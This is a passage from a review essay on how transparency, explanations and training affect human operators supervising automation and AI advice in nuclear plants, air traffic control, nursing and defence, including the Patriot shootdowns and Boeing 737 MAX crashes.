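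### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments in safety-critical fields published between 2000 and the start of 2021, and found 17 that met their criteria. Nine of these measured situation awareness. Two, both on supervising drones, found that transparency improved it overall. Another found that transparency improved comprehension and projection among people watching an autonomous squad member, a robot that accompanies soldiers. Two more had mixed results, the other four found no effect, and none of the nine found that transparency reduced awareness.

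In one experiment, participants supervised a robot in a maze. The robot's messages described the obstacle it had detected and which way it was turning. Adding that it turned "in order to avoid a collision" didn't improve participants' situation awareness, probably because they could guess the purpose of the turn. The addition increased the workload they reported, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

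That was one of only two experiments in which workload rose. In the other, people's eyes rested longer on the displays. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction, so the review gives little support to Miller's concern that transparency overloads operators. But few participants were under pressure comparable to that in a busy control room.

Transparency seemed most useful when people had to accept or reject an agent's proposals. In three of the experiments with this task, people given fuller information accepted correct proposals and rejected incorrect ones more often. Fuller information slowed responses in one experiment, sped them up in two and made no difference in another. The benefits of transparency were unclear when people only watched a system.

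The review counts and compares results instead of pooling them, because some papers reported too few statistics. An experiment with 10 participants therefore counts as much as one with 176. Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people without relevant expertise, mostly students and members of the public. Four tested people who normally did the kind of task being studied, and two of those four tested car drivers.

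Experts also disagree about how to read these experiments. The National Academies committee cites work by Selkowitz and colleagues as showing that an agent's predictions improved awareness, performance and trust. Skraaning and colleagues call the awareness effects in the 2016 part of that work small, and note that the data did not support some other effects that Chen's model predicts. They add that researchers put different information at the same level of the model, so two experiments on "level 2" may have tested different displays.

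### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. Two tested local automation, such as controllers and protective programs for individual pieces of equipment. The other tested an agent that took over the whole procedure for starting the plant from cold. The table combines their results with details from the review by van de Merwe and colleagues.

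| Automation | What the fuller display added | Situation awareness | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | What the automation was doing, and what had failed | No change in self-ratings | Faster responses, more problems detected |
| Local | The same, with messages on why equipment had failed | Higher self-ratings | Faster responses, more problems detected |
| Agent running the start-up | Separate displays of the agent's steps, alerts and history | No change on a measure of how well operators followed the plant | Fewer problems detected, fewer checks of the system |

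Operators also found the tasks less demanding when they could see what the local automation was doing. These benefits matter because the participants were professionals working in a realistic control room. Showing the reasons for failures may have helped too. However, only self-ratings showed this, and a clear message could make operators more confident without making them more aware of the rest of the plant.

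When the agent ran the start-up, the fuller displays didn't help and may have done harm. Operators could follow the agent directly on these displays, but they detected fewer problems in the plant. Without the displays, they had to work out the agent's progress from readings such as temperatures and pressures, which kept them looking at the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators couldn't monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

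Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about assuming that transparency helps with agents as it does with local automation. This is a serious problem for Endsley's position, because many of the AI systems people now supervise act more like the start-up agent than like a controller for a single valve. However, the start-up experiment changed both the type of automation and the place where the information appeared, so it can't show whether the agent's activity would have been easier to follow if the information had appeared beside the relevant equipment.

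### Air traffic controllers and the plain display

The experiment by Westin and colleagues, in which controllers saw a line, a diagram or a diagram with text, was part of a European project called MAHALO. The researchers also varied how closely the advice matched how each controller would have solved the conflict. According to Fennedy and colleagues, this match affected the controllers' responses, but transparency had no main effect, meaning that the three displays didn't lead to measurably different results when averaged over the other conditions.

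MAHALO's outcomes included acceptance, agreement and workload, so it is not a direct test of situation awareness. But it does suggest that explaining advice has limited effect. There is little to explain when the advice matches what the controller would have done anyway, and when it differs, a reason may not persuade an experienced controller to change a strategy that already works.

ARTIMATION, another European project, used an agent that tries many combinations of turns and selects the best one. In *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) showed nine experienced controllers three versions of its display. The "black box" version gave only the recommended solution. A heat map added green areas for safe paths and red areas for conflicting ones. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient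 alternative, and what to do if the controller waited.

Eight of the nine controllers preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. One said that controllers "have one second to understand the proposal". The controllers also found the coloured areas cluttered and objected to the red, which in their work means that immediate action is needed. Some of this criticism is more about the drawing than about giving reasons, so a better design might have been more popular.

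Hurter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more explanation increased situation awareness. After using each version, controllers rated on a five-point scale whether it had improved their awareness of the conflict. The averages were 3.00 for the black box, 3.11 for the heat map and 3.22 for the storyboard. With only nine controllers, two of them rating the storyboard one point higher than the black box would produce the gap between the lowest and highest averages. The paper gives no significance test, and these are self-ratings, so they provide almost no evidence that awareness improved.

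The controllers' answers about understanding were even less favourable, as the extra information apparently did not give them a better sense of the agent's reasons. In easy scenarios, they rated their understanding of why the agent had chosen a solution at 4.33 with both the black box and the heat map, and 4.22 with the storyboard. In hard scenarios, they rated it at 3.44 with all three versions.

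Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared the black box and heat map again, with 11 experts and 10 students near the end of their training. They estimated workload from the ratio of slow theta brain waves at the front of the head to faster alpha waves further back. Theta activity tends to increase with mental effort and alpha activity tends to decrease, so a higher ratio suggests more effort.

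Both groups showed less effort with the heat map, and participants as a whole were more willing to use it. The black box may therefore have taken more effort to use than the controllers in the earlier sessions believed. The heat map showed which turns were safe, so people may not have had to work this out themselves. But the sensors would also have recorded lower effort if people accepted the solution without checking it, and Cartocci and colleagues didn't report whether participants made better decisions. Each person also provided data from only one scenario per display.

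In interviews, the experts still favoured the black box and worried that the heat map could hide critical information. The questionnaire covered situation awareness, but the results section includes no figures for it. This recent experiment therefore adds to the evidence that pictures can reduce workload, but does not show whether they improve situation awareness.

### Why the results differ

Participants in laboratory tasks usually have little to do besides make the decision that the display supports. A student choosing between two vehicles can study the graphs without neglecting anything else, but a nuclear operator who studies an agent's progress has to stop looking at the plant. This would explain why the fuller display helped the students but not the crews supervising the start-up agent.

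Realism can't be the whole explanation, though, since licensed crews did benefit when the information concerned local automation. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite experiments with professionals in aviation and ship navigation as generally supporting transparency. How much professionals benefit may depend more on whether they can take in the information while doing their usual work. For example, an operator looking at a pump can see a warning beside it but would have to look away to read a separate screen.

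Another possible explanation is expertise. Experienced operators learn less from a fuller display than newcomers do, but still have to attend to it. Paleja and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found this pattern when people worked with a robot in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, explanations of how the robot made decisions improved people's situation awareness. In another, novices performed better with this kind of help, though too much of it could overload them. Experts performed worse with it, apparently because the attention it required outweighed the benefit of the extra awareness.

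These experts were skilled at a task in a game, not professionals supervising a potentially lethal system. In the brain measurements by Cartocci and colleagues, the heat map appeared to reduce effort about equally in novices and experts, which also counts against a simple division between the two groups. But with only 21 people, the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

The content of the display may matter more than the amount. Despite its name, ARTIMATION's "black box" display showed each aircraft's future path, the order in which the controller should give instructions, and how close the aircraft would come to each other. In Chen's model, these are the proposed action and the predicted outcome, without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggested this combination for urgent situations. The controllers' preference for it is therefore evidence against adding an explanation to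 a good display, but not against display transparency.

Reasons also differ in whether they concern the situation, the system's workings, or both. An operator who learns that a pump stopped because it lost power learns something about the plant, and may check what else has lost power. A heat map of the solutions that an algorithm tried is partly about the traffic and partly about how the algorithm searched. Understanding the search could help a controller predict the agent's future behavior, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their picture of the aircraft now. This may be why the nuclear operators rated their awareness higher after learning why equipment had failed, while the controllers gained little from seeing the agent's alternatives. Nobody seems to have tested this distinction directly, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

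Some automation may need no display during normal operation. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car without telling the driver how. The driver couldn't use the information in time. But leaving out the display is dangerous when a person may have to step in, as Boeing 737 MAX pilots had to when MCAS pushed the nose down.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving novice and experienced controllers the same traffic with three displays: the advice alone, the advice with predicted paths, and the advice with predicted paths and a reason. The researchers would need to freeze the simulation and ask the controllers about the whole sector, including aircraft that the agent had ignored. If adding the reason improved answers about the conflict but worsened those about the other aircraft, Endsley and Miller would both be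 partly right.

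## Whether explanations help operators catch the system's errors

An explanation can make operators' decisions more accurate on average while making them worse at catching the system's errors. Most advice from a good system is correct, so operators who become more willing to accept any advice will usually make more correct decisions. But employers keep a person in charge mainly to catch the system's errors.

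A short formula separates the two effects. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the operator either accepts the system's answer or chooses the other one. Then:

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Here p is the share of advice that is correct, a is the share of correct advice the operator accepts, and b is the share of wrong advice the operator rejects. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, with p set to 0.9.

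| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (a) | 90% | 97% |
| Wrong advice rejected (b) | 50% | 30% |
| Joint accuracy | 86% | 90.3% |
| Correct advice rejected, per 1,000 decisions | 90 | 27 |
| Wrong advice accepted, per 1,000 decisions | 50 | 70 |

The accuracy in the right-hand column is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.903. An operator who accepted everything without looking would score 0.90, which is almost the same.

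With the explanation, operators reject correct advice 63 fewer times but accept wrong advice 20 more times. The explanation therefore does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. In air traffic control that ratio is probably much higher, because a controller who rejects a sound turn can usually find another safe one. Controllers also have more than two options, so after rejecting a bad turn they still have to find a good one.

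### Nursing students and misleading predictions

In their AI Frontiers essay *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment they had published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

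Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: no AI, the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, and both the estimate and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the estimate made no significant difference.

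The figure "120% worse" is the change in participants' concern as a percentage of the gap between their ratings of emergencies and other cases without AI. It can exceed 100% because it isn't a share of wrong answers. Suppose participants would normally rate their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 3 for stable patients, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading estimate lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 3, the drop equals the whole gap, so the result is 100% worse. At 120%, the rating falls to 2.2, so the emergency worries them less than a stable patient normally would.

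Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data didn't support the AI's prediction, which is when the annotations should have helped. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Participants without AI had handled some of these cases easily, so the misleading prediction impaired a judgment people could have made alone. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and the team doesn't attribute the collapse to laziness.

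Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects people. All participants rated records on a screen and couldn't see the patient. The 96% to 120% range describes the most misleading estimates, not the average effect of using the system. Still, the undergraduates were training for the job in question, so they were closer to real operators than the participants in most experiments on explanations.

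### Testing people and system together

Morey and colleagues conclude that developers and employers must test people and AI together. Testing the algorithm alone can't reveal how its mistakes affect the people who use it. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists a second minimum requirement, that the tests cover the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak.

The results for strong and weak performance also need to stay separate. Suppose 95% of a system's estimates improve nurses' judgment by 60% and the other 5% worsen it by 110%. The average is an improvement of about 50%, and a hospital that saw only this figure would not know about the failures.

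Morey and colleagues acknowledge that joint testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases. They also warn against assuming that a system is safe once its developers have patched the failures found in testing, because no test covers every situation. They would rather use the tests to help people recognise and recover from failures. The test with planted errors suggested earlier is a simple form of this, but an employer should mix in plenty of correct advice so that operators can't pass by rejecting everything.

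### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

The pattern in the illustrative table also appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system also judged each car and was correct 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw the reasons for it, two separate assessments (one from the photographs and one from the car's specifications), or both the reasons and the assessments.

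*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) studied software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants each checked 20 alerts after the event. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdict, a second could also explore the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot that drew on the same evidence. Everyone recorded a judgment before and after using the interface.

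In the table, "errors caught" for the cars means the share of wrong verdicts that people rejected. For the drones, it means how often people who had judged an alert correctly stuck with their judgment when the software contradicted them.

| Help added to the verdict | Correct decisions | Errors caught | Score for always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: reasons and separate assessments | 62% → 67% | 44% → 35% | 75% |
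| Drones: dashboard | 62% → 74% | 57% → 29% | 70% |
| Drones: chatbot | 62% → 71% | 57% → 11% | 70% |

All three kinds of help raised accuracy, but people caught fewer of the system's errors. People using the drone dashboard scored higher than they would have by accepting every verdict. Those using the chatbot scored barely higher than that, and the car buyers scored lower.

In the car experiment, reasons were less harmful than the separate assessments. Averaged over the groups, reasons raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 70% to 75%, while rejection of wrong ones went from 40% to 38%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore conclude that reasons improved accuracy but did not help people tell good advice from bad. The students who chose between unmanned vehicles in the previous section's experiment showed a similar pattern.

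None of these people were working operators. The car experiment excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Nguyen and colleagues call their participants operators, but recruited them for their experience with AI and don't describe them as drone or security staff. Each group had only 19 people, and each person could contribute at most six wrong alerts to the second column, so its percentages are rough.

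Professionals may also have the opposite weakness. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that experts tend to discount even good advice, while novices tend to follow bad advice. The emergency clinicians described earlier often kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation. For such people, an explanation that makes them more willing to accept advice could prevent many mistakes and might have little effect on how many of the system's errors they miss.

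People don't always over-rely on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help switched from a correct answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI. But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time.

### When an explanation can expose an error

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the answer is correct. In one example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit, which a person could confirm only by solving the maze. If the AI also highlights the route, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it runs through a wall.

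Even here, the check is imperfect, because an explanation can be wrong when the system's answer is right. If a highlighted route hits a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. Similarly, a controller who finds a false statement in an agent's reasons knows that something is wrong, but the recommended turn might still be safe by luck.

Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental results on explanations. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations mostly showed which factors had influenced the AI. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided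 which explanations counted as checkable. A stronger test would classify the explanations first and then predict the results.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, come closer to such a test. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out and the risk of accepting it, and often won't check if that takes almost as much effort as doing the task. In five maze experiments with 731 people in total, explanations made no difference to over-reliance when the maze was easy. They reduced it when the maze was hard, especially when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

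This is the best evidence here that explanations can help people catch errors, although none of it comes from operators at work. Real operators have more at stake than people solving mazes for pay, which should encourage them to check, but they also meet errors much less often. Someone who checks every piece of advice will find an error about once in four checks if a quarter of the advice is wrong, but only about once in 50 if 2% is wrong. At five seconds each, 50 checks take more than four minutes, and a busy controller may reasonably prefer to use that time on other aircraft.

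A good explanation for catching errors therefore states a fact that the operator can compare quickly with something outside the system. These made-up examples show the difference:

| What the system says | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Aircraft D will be above A" | Look at D's altitude, or recall the last instruction to its pilot |
| "Heart rate steady for six hours" | Look at the chart |
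| "Altitude was the main factor in this advice" | Decide whether that sounds sensible |
| "94% confident" | Accept it or not, unless earlier results show what the number is worth |

The first two statements would expose the system's mistake if they were false, but the other two could be true even when the recommendation is bad.

In the nursing experiment, participants followed the misleading estimate even though the annotations pointed to real data in the patient's record. This suggests that giving operators data to check isn't enough to help them catch errors. One reason may be that a nurse has to weigh several vital signs together to judge whether a patient is in danger, so no single annotation could show whether the estimate was right. Participants could also read a complete answer from the red bar without effort. To help operators catch errors, an explanation may have to be as easy to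 see as the advice itself.

### Explanations that only persuade

Explanations can make advice more convincing without helping people judge it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Some also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as text, a bar chart or coloured highlights. The rest saw no explanation.

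Text explanations were the most persuasive. When the AI disagreed with people, those who got a text explanation had about 6.5 times the odds of switching to its answer, compared with those who got no explanation. People without AI experience who got a text explanation switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with AI experience were misled much less often, but they also followed correct advice less often. These are descriptive comparisons between small subgroups, so the exact percentages matter less than how close the 73% and 77% are.

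The drone chatbot may have worked the same way. Participants rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard but gave up correct judgments more often after using it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its fluent summaries made doubtful evidence harder to notice, while the dashboard left people to inspect the data themselves.

Showing people that an AI's assessments agree can also make them more likely to accept its verdict, even when it is wrong. When the photographs and the specifications led the AI to the same verdict on a car, showing this to people raised their acceptance of correct verdicts from 71% to 80% but cut their rejection of wrong ones from 38% to 25%. The agreement was no evidence that a verdict was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model,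 which could make the same mistake twice. Showing people that the assessments disagreed had no effect on their decisions. An operator who sees a radar assessment and a camera assessment side by side could easily treat them as independent evidence even when one model produced both.

Some explanations also don't reflect how the system reached its answer, because many methods for explaining complex models only approximate what the model did. Fok and Weld think this is largely irrelevant to the decision, because people need to know whether the answer is right, not how the system found it. For example, a true warning that a left turn conflicts with aircraft C is useful even if the system ruled out left turns for another reason.

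That holds only if the operator can check the whole answer. Suppose the agent recommends a right turn because it has the wrong altitude for D, but its explanation mentions only the conflict with C. The controller checks C, finds the agent is right about it, and approves a turn toward D. The explanation was true and checkable, but it directed attention away from the mistake. Explanations that misstate the system's reasoning also build poor mental models, because they teach the operator to expect habits the system doesn't have. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people predict how a system will behave in other cases.

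### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the main remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some help people understand the system and how reliable it is, through explanations or statements of how certain it is. Others make people consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by requiring them to give an answer before they see the AI's. Employers can also address over-reliance in training.

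People who decide before seeing the advice have their own answer to compare it with. In the aircraft D example, a controller who remembers telling D to stop climbing would probably not choose a right turn. The agent's advice to turn right would then surprise the controller, who would have a good reason to read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues found that people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer as when it didn't.

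But this means deciding first does little to help people catch errors they share with the system. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. In each of these cases, the AI had agreed with their first choice, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers later judged the instruction too well hidden, but it is reasonably similar to an error in the details of an explanation.

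The longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they also were to change it. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still rejected about half of the corrections they needed. Similarly, Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, methods that forced people to think reduced their reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice.

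An employer that judges such a method by joint accuracy alone might drop it too soon. In the formula, when p is 0.9, each percentage point lost in accepting correct advice (a) cancels nine points gained in rejecting wrong advice (b). Suppose deciding first lowers a from 97% to 92% and raises b from 30% to 60%. Joint accuracy falls from 90.3% to 88.8%, even though operators now miss 40 of the system's errors in 1,000 decisions instead of 70.

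The delay is harder to avoid. In the experiment with fictional aliens, answering first made people under time pressure less likely to follow poor advice, but they took about a third longer. That may be acceptable for a controller with two minutes to separate two aircraft, but not for a driver with five seconds.

Employers could require controllers to give their own answer first for only some decisions. Nguyen and colleagues propose slowing people down when the system has low confidence, for example by making them match its claim to a specific trend in the data before they act. This would miss the errors the system makes with high confidence, some of which the researchers deliberately included in their experiment. An employer could instead ask for a first answer on a random sample of advisories during quiet periods. Controllers would keep practising their own judgment, and employers could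 see from the records how often they give it up for advice that later proves wrong. Controllers would still not have this protection during the busiest minutes.

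## What training can teach, and when it goes out of date

Operators who have never seen an AI system fail have little reason to expect it to, and training can change that before their first shift. It can teach them the procedures for using the system, how the system works, where it fails, and what went wrong in real cases. It can also show them what failures look like by having them practise with some. Researchers have tested this kind of practice more directly than most of the other training, but they usually tested people within hours, so it's hard to say how long the benefits last.

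### Warnings and practised failures

A procedure tells operators what to do and in what order, for example, to compare a diagnosis with the instruments before approving a repair. It is quick to teach, but operators may stop following it once the system has been right for several hours.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether practice with failures works better than a warning. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, and they also had two side tasks.

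All the students first spent a session learning to find and manage faults without the aid. The instructors then warned them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. The experimenter told the second group afterwards how many faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

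| | Warned only | Warned, and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning had little effect until the students experienced a failure. After that, the two groups did about equally well. A simulator is a much better place for that first failure than a control room, where it could cause an accident. The analysis included only 23 students, so the percentages are rough (18% is two people out of 11), but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance.

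Practice with missed alarms didn't help with the wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, also with 24 people, tested the reverse. One group practised with false diagnoses, and the other only heard that failures might occur. Practice made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. It also reduced careless checking but didn't eliminate it. The students seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis as if they were separate systems. Bahner and colleagues therefore advise trainers to include failures of every function. Practice with an air traffic agent would then include at least one conflict that the agent fails to detect and one unsafe turn that it recommends.

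Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the idea again with 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen the early failure also checked more of the relevant readings (97%, compared with 92% for the others).

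Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. An instructor who only counted clicks would have passed all five, so it would be better to ask trainees what each reading implies about the diagnosis.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to let a decision aid replace one's own checking. It found the bias in both experts and novices. The Berlin experiments don't necessarily contradict this, because a method can reduce errors without preventing them all. The review also found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. A trainee who catches every planted error in a quiet classroom may therefore still miss errors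 in a busy sector.

### How the system works and where it fails

General training in AI offers limited protection against its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Doctors who got deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases scored about 73% on average, while those who got error-free suggestions scored about 85%. The training didn't stop doctors from following bad advice, but it may have reduced the effect, which the study couldn't measure because it had no untrained group.

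A course on one particular system can be more specific. ShadowBox Training's *AIQ* (2021) describes a cognitive tutorial as an introduction that gives users a better mental model of the AI system they work with. *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) presents such tutorials as a way to add to or replace the explanations an algorithm generates. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues argue that users need to know both how a system works and why it did a particular thing. A tutorial mainly teaches how the system works.

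In *Explicit Rule Learning*, a dissertation that Mueller supervised, Linja (2023) developed one kind of tutorial and tested it on software that recognises handwritten digits. Each lesson begins with a "rule card", a page describing one pattern in the system's behaviour. The rule on one card is that the software often mistakes a zero for a six if the writer leaves the circle open. The card shows examples that fit the rule and examples that don't, and gives the error rate (78 in 100 open zeros). Trainees then predict what the software will do with new digits and learn immediately whether they were right.

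In the last of four experiments with digits, people without training predicted the software's answer correctly 74% of the time. Those who saw only the rule cards scored 85%, those who only practised scored 88%, and those who did both scored 91%. In the first experiment, people saw examples without a stated rule and scored between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing. Better-chosen examples helped more in a later experiment, but not as much as rules with practice. Instructors who show trainees examples of an agent's mistakes should therefore probably also say what the mistakes have in common.

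Linja then applied the method to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which steers the car while the driver supervises. One rule was that the car tends to drive in the middle of residential roads without lane markings. Forty-seven students learned two rules each, watched short videos that stopped before something happened, and wrote down what they expected the car to do next. They scored 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on those they hadn't. Their trust in the system also fell, which is reasonable after a lesson on its faults, but the experiment can't show whether they then trusted it the right amount.

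Predicting the car's behaviour in these videos was easier than supervising the car. The video stopped at the critical moment and sometimes pointed out what to look at, whereas a driver has to notice the moment without help. The students also took the test straight after the lesson. The lesson can also go out of date, because its rules came from what drivers posted online in the six weeks after a software release in October 2021. Linja needed almost six weeks to prepare the material, so a developer that changes the software every month could make a lesson obsolete before anyone teaches it.

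Many operators get much less information about failures than these students did. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* reports that trainers from the company that made a system often demonstrate it with perfected data that highlights what it does especially well. The paper recommends training people with real data from the site where they will use the system, and letting them experience its limits before they encounter them at work.

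### Training for stress

Operators may know how a system fails and still be unable to use that knowledge under pressure. After the Vincennes shootdown in 1988, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, whose products included stress-exposure training. Trainees first learn how stress affects attention and judgment. They then practise skills for dealing with it, such as returning their attention to the most important task. Finally, they do their actual job under pressure that increases from one session to the next. The increase is gradual because people who face full pressure from the start may have no attention left for learning.

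A 1996 meta-analysis by Saunders, Driskell and colleagues combined 37 studies, with 1,837 participants, of stress inoculation, the clinical method on which the training builds. It found that trained people were less anxious and performed better under stress. The correlation with performance was about 0.3, or an improvement of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. In a later experiment, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that the benefits carried over to a new source of stress and to a new task. This matters for operators because their training cannot cover every emergency.

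Neither result shows that the training helps people catch an AI system's errors. Time pressure made people follow more poor advice in the experiment with fictional aliens, so it makes sense to plant errors in the busiest training sessions as well as the easy ones. An experiment would need to test whether trainees who catch the planted errors also catch errors at work.

### The Patriot shootdowns

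The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefings improve performance on average. Debriefings of real accidents can also include failures that an instructor wouldn't have thought of. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

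In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired.

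The operators were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. The system ran largely automatically, which suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had expected. In Iraq, the batteries engaged only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would have been false. This error rate is invented, but it shows why a crew needs to know how many friendly aircraft are around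 as well as how accurate the system is. A short briefing on arrival could have covered this.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's automation doesn't use machine learning, but its pilots were in the same position as many operators of AI systems because software they didn't know about acted on bad data. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

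MCAS, the software described earlier, responded to a faulty sensor by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which pushed the nose down. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. Pilots who flew an earlier 737 could move to the MAX after a computer-based course, without simulator training. Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise a stabiliser problem and use an existing procedure, which involved flipping two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor.

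The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit. The crew used the stabilizer trim cutout switches and continued to their destination. However, Indonesian investigators found that they didn't record the full problem or their use of the switches in the maintenance log. The next crew therefore started without this information, though a proper debriefing might have passed it on and saved them.

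After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how to respond. The Ethiopian crew knew the procedure and used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The reports on both systems describe failures in all three areas:

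| What was missing | Patriot | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| From training | Practice in recognising false alarms; the threats specific to Iraq | Any mention of MCAS before the first crash; simulator practice with its failure |
| From the displays | A wider picture of the airspace, because the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived | A working warning on most aircraft that the two angle sensors disagreed; a clear cause among several simultaneous alerts |
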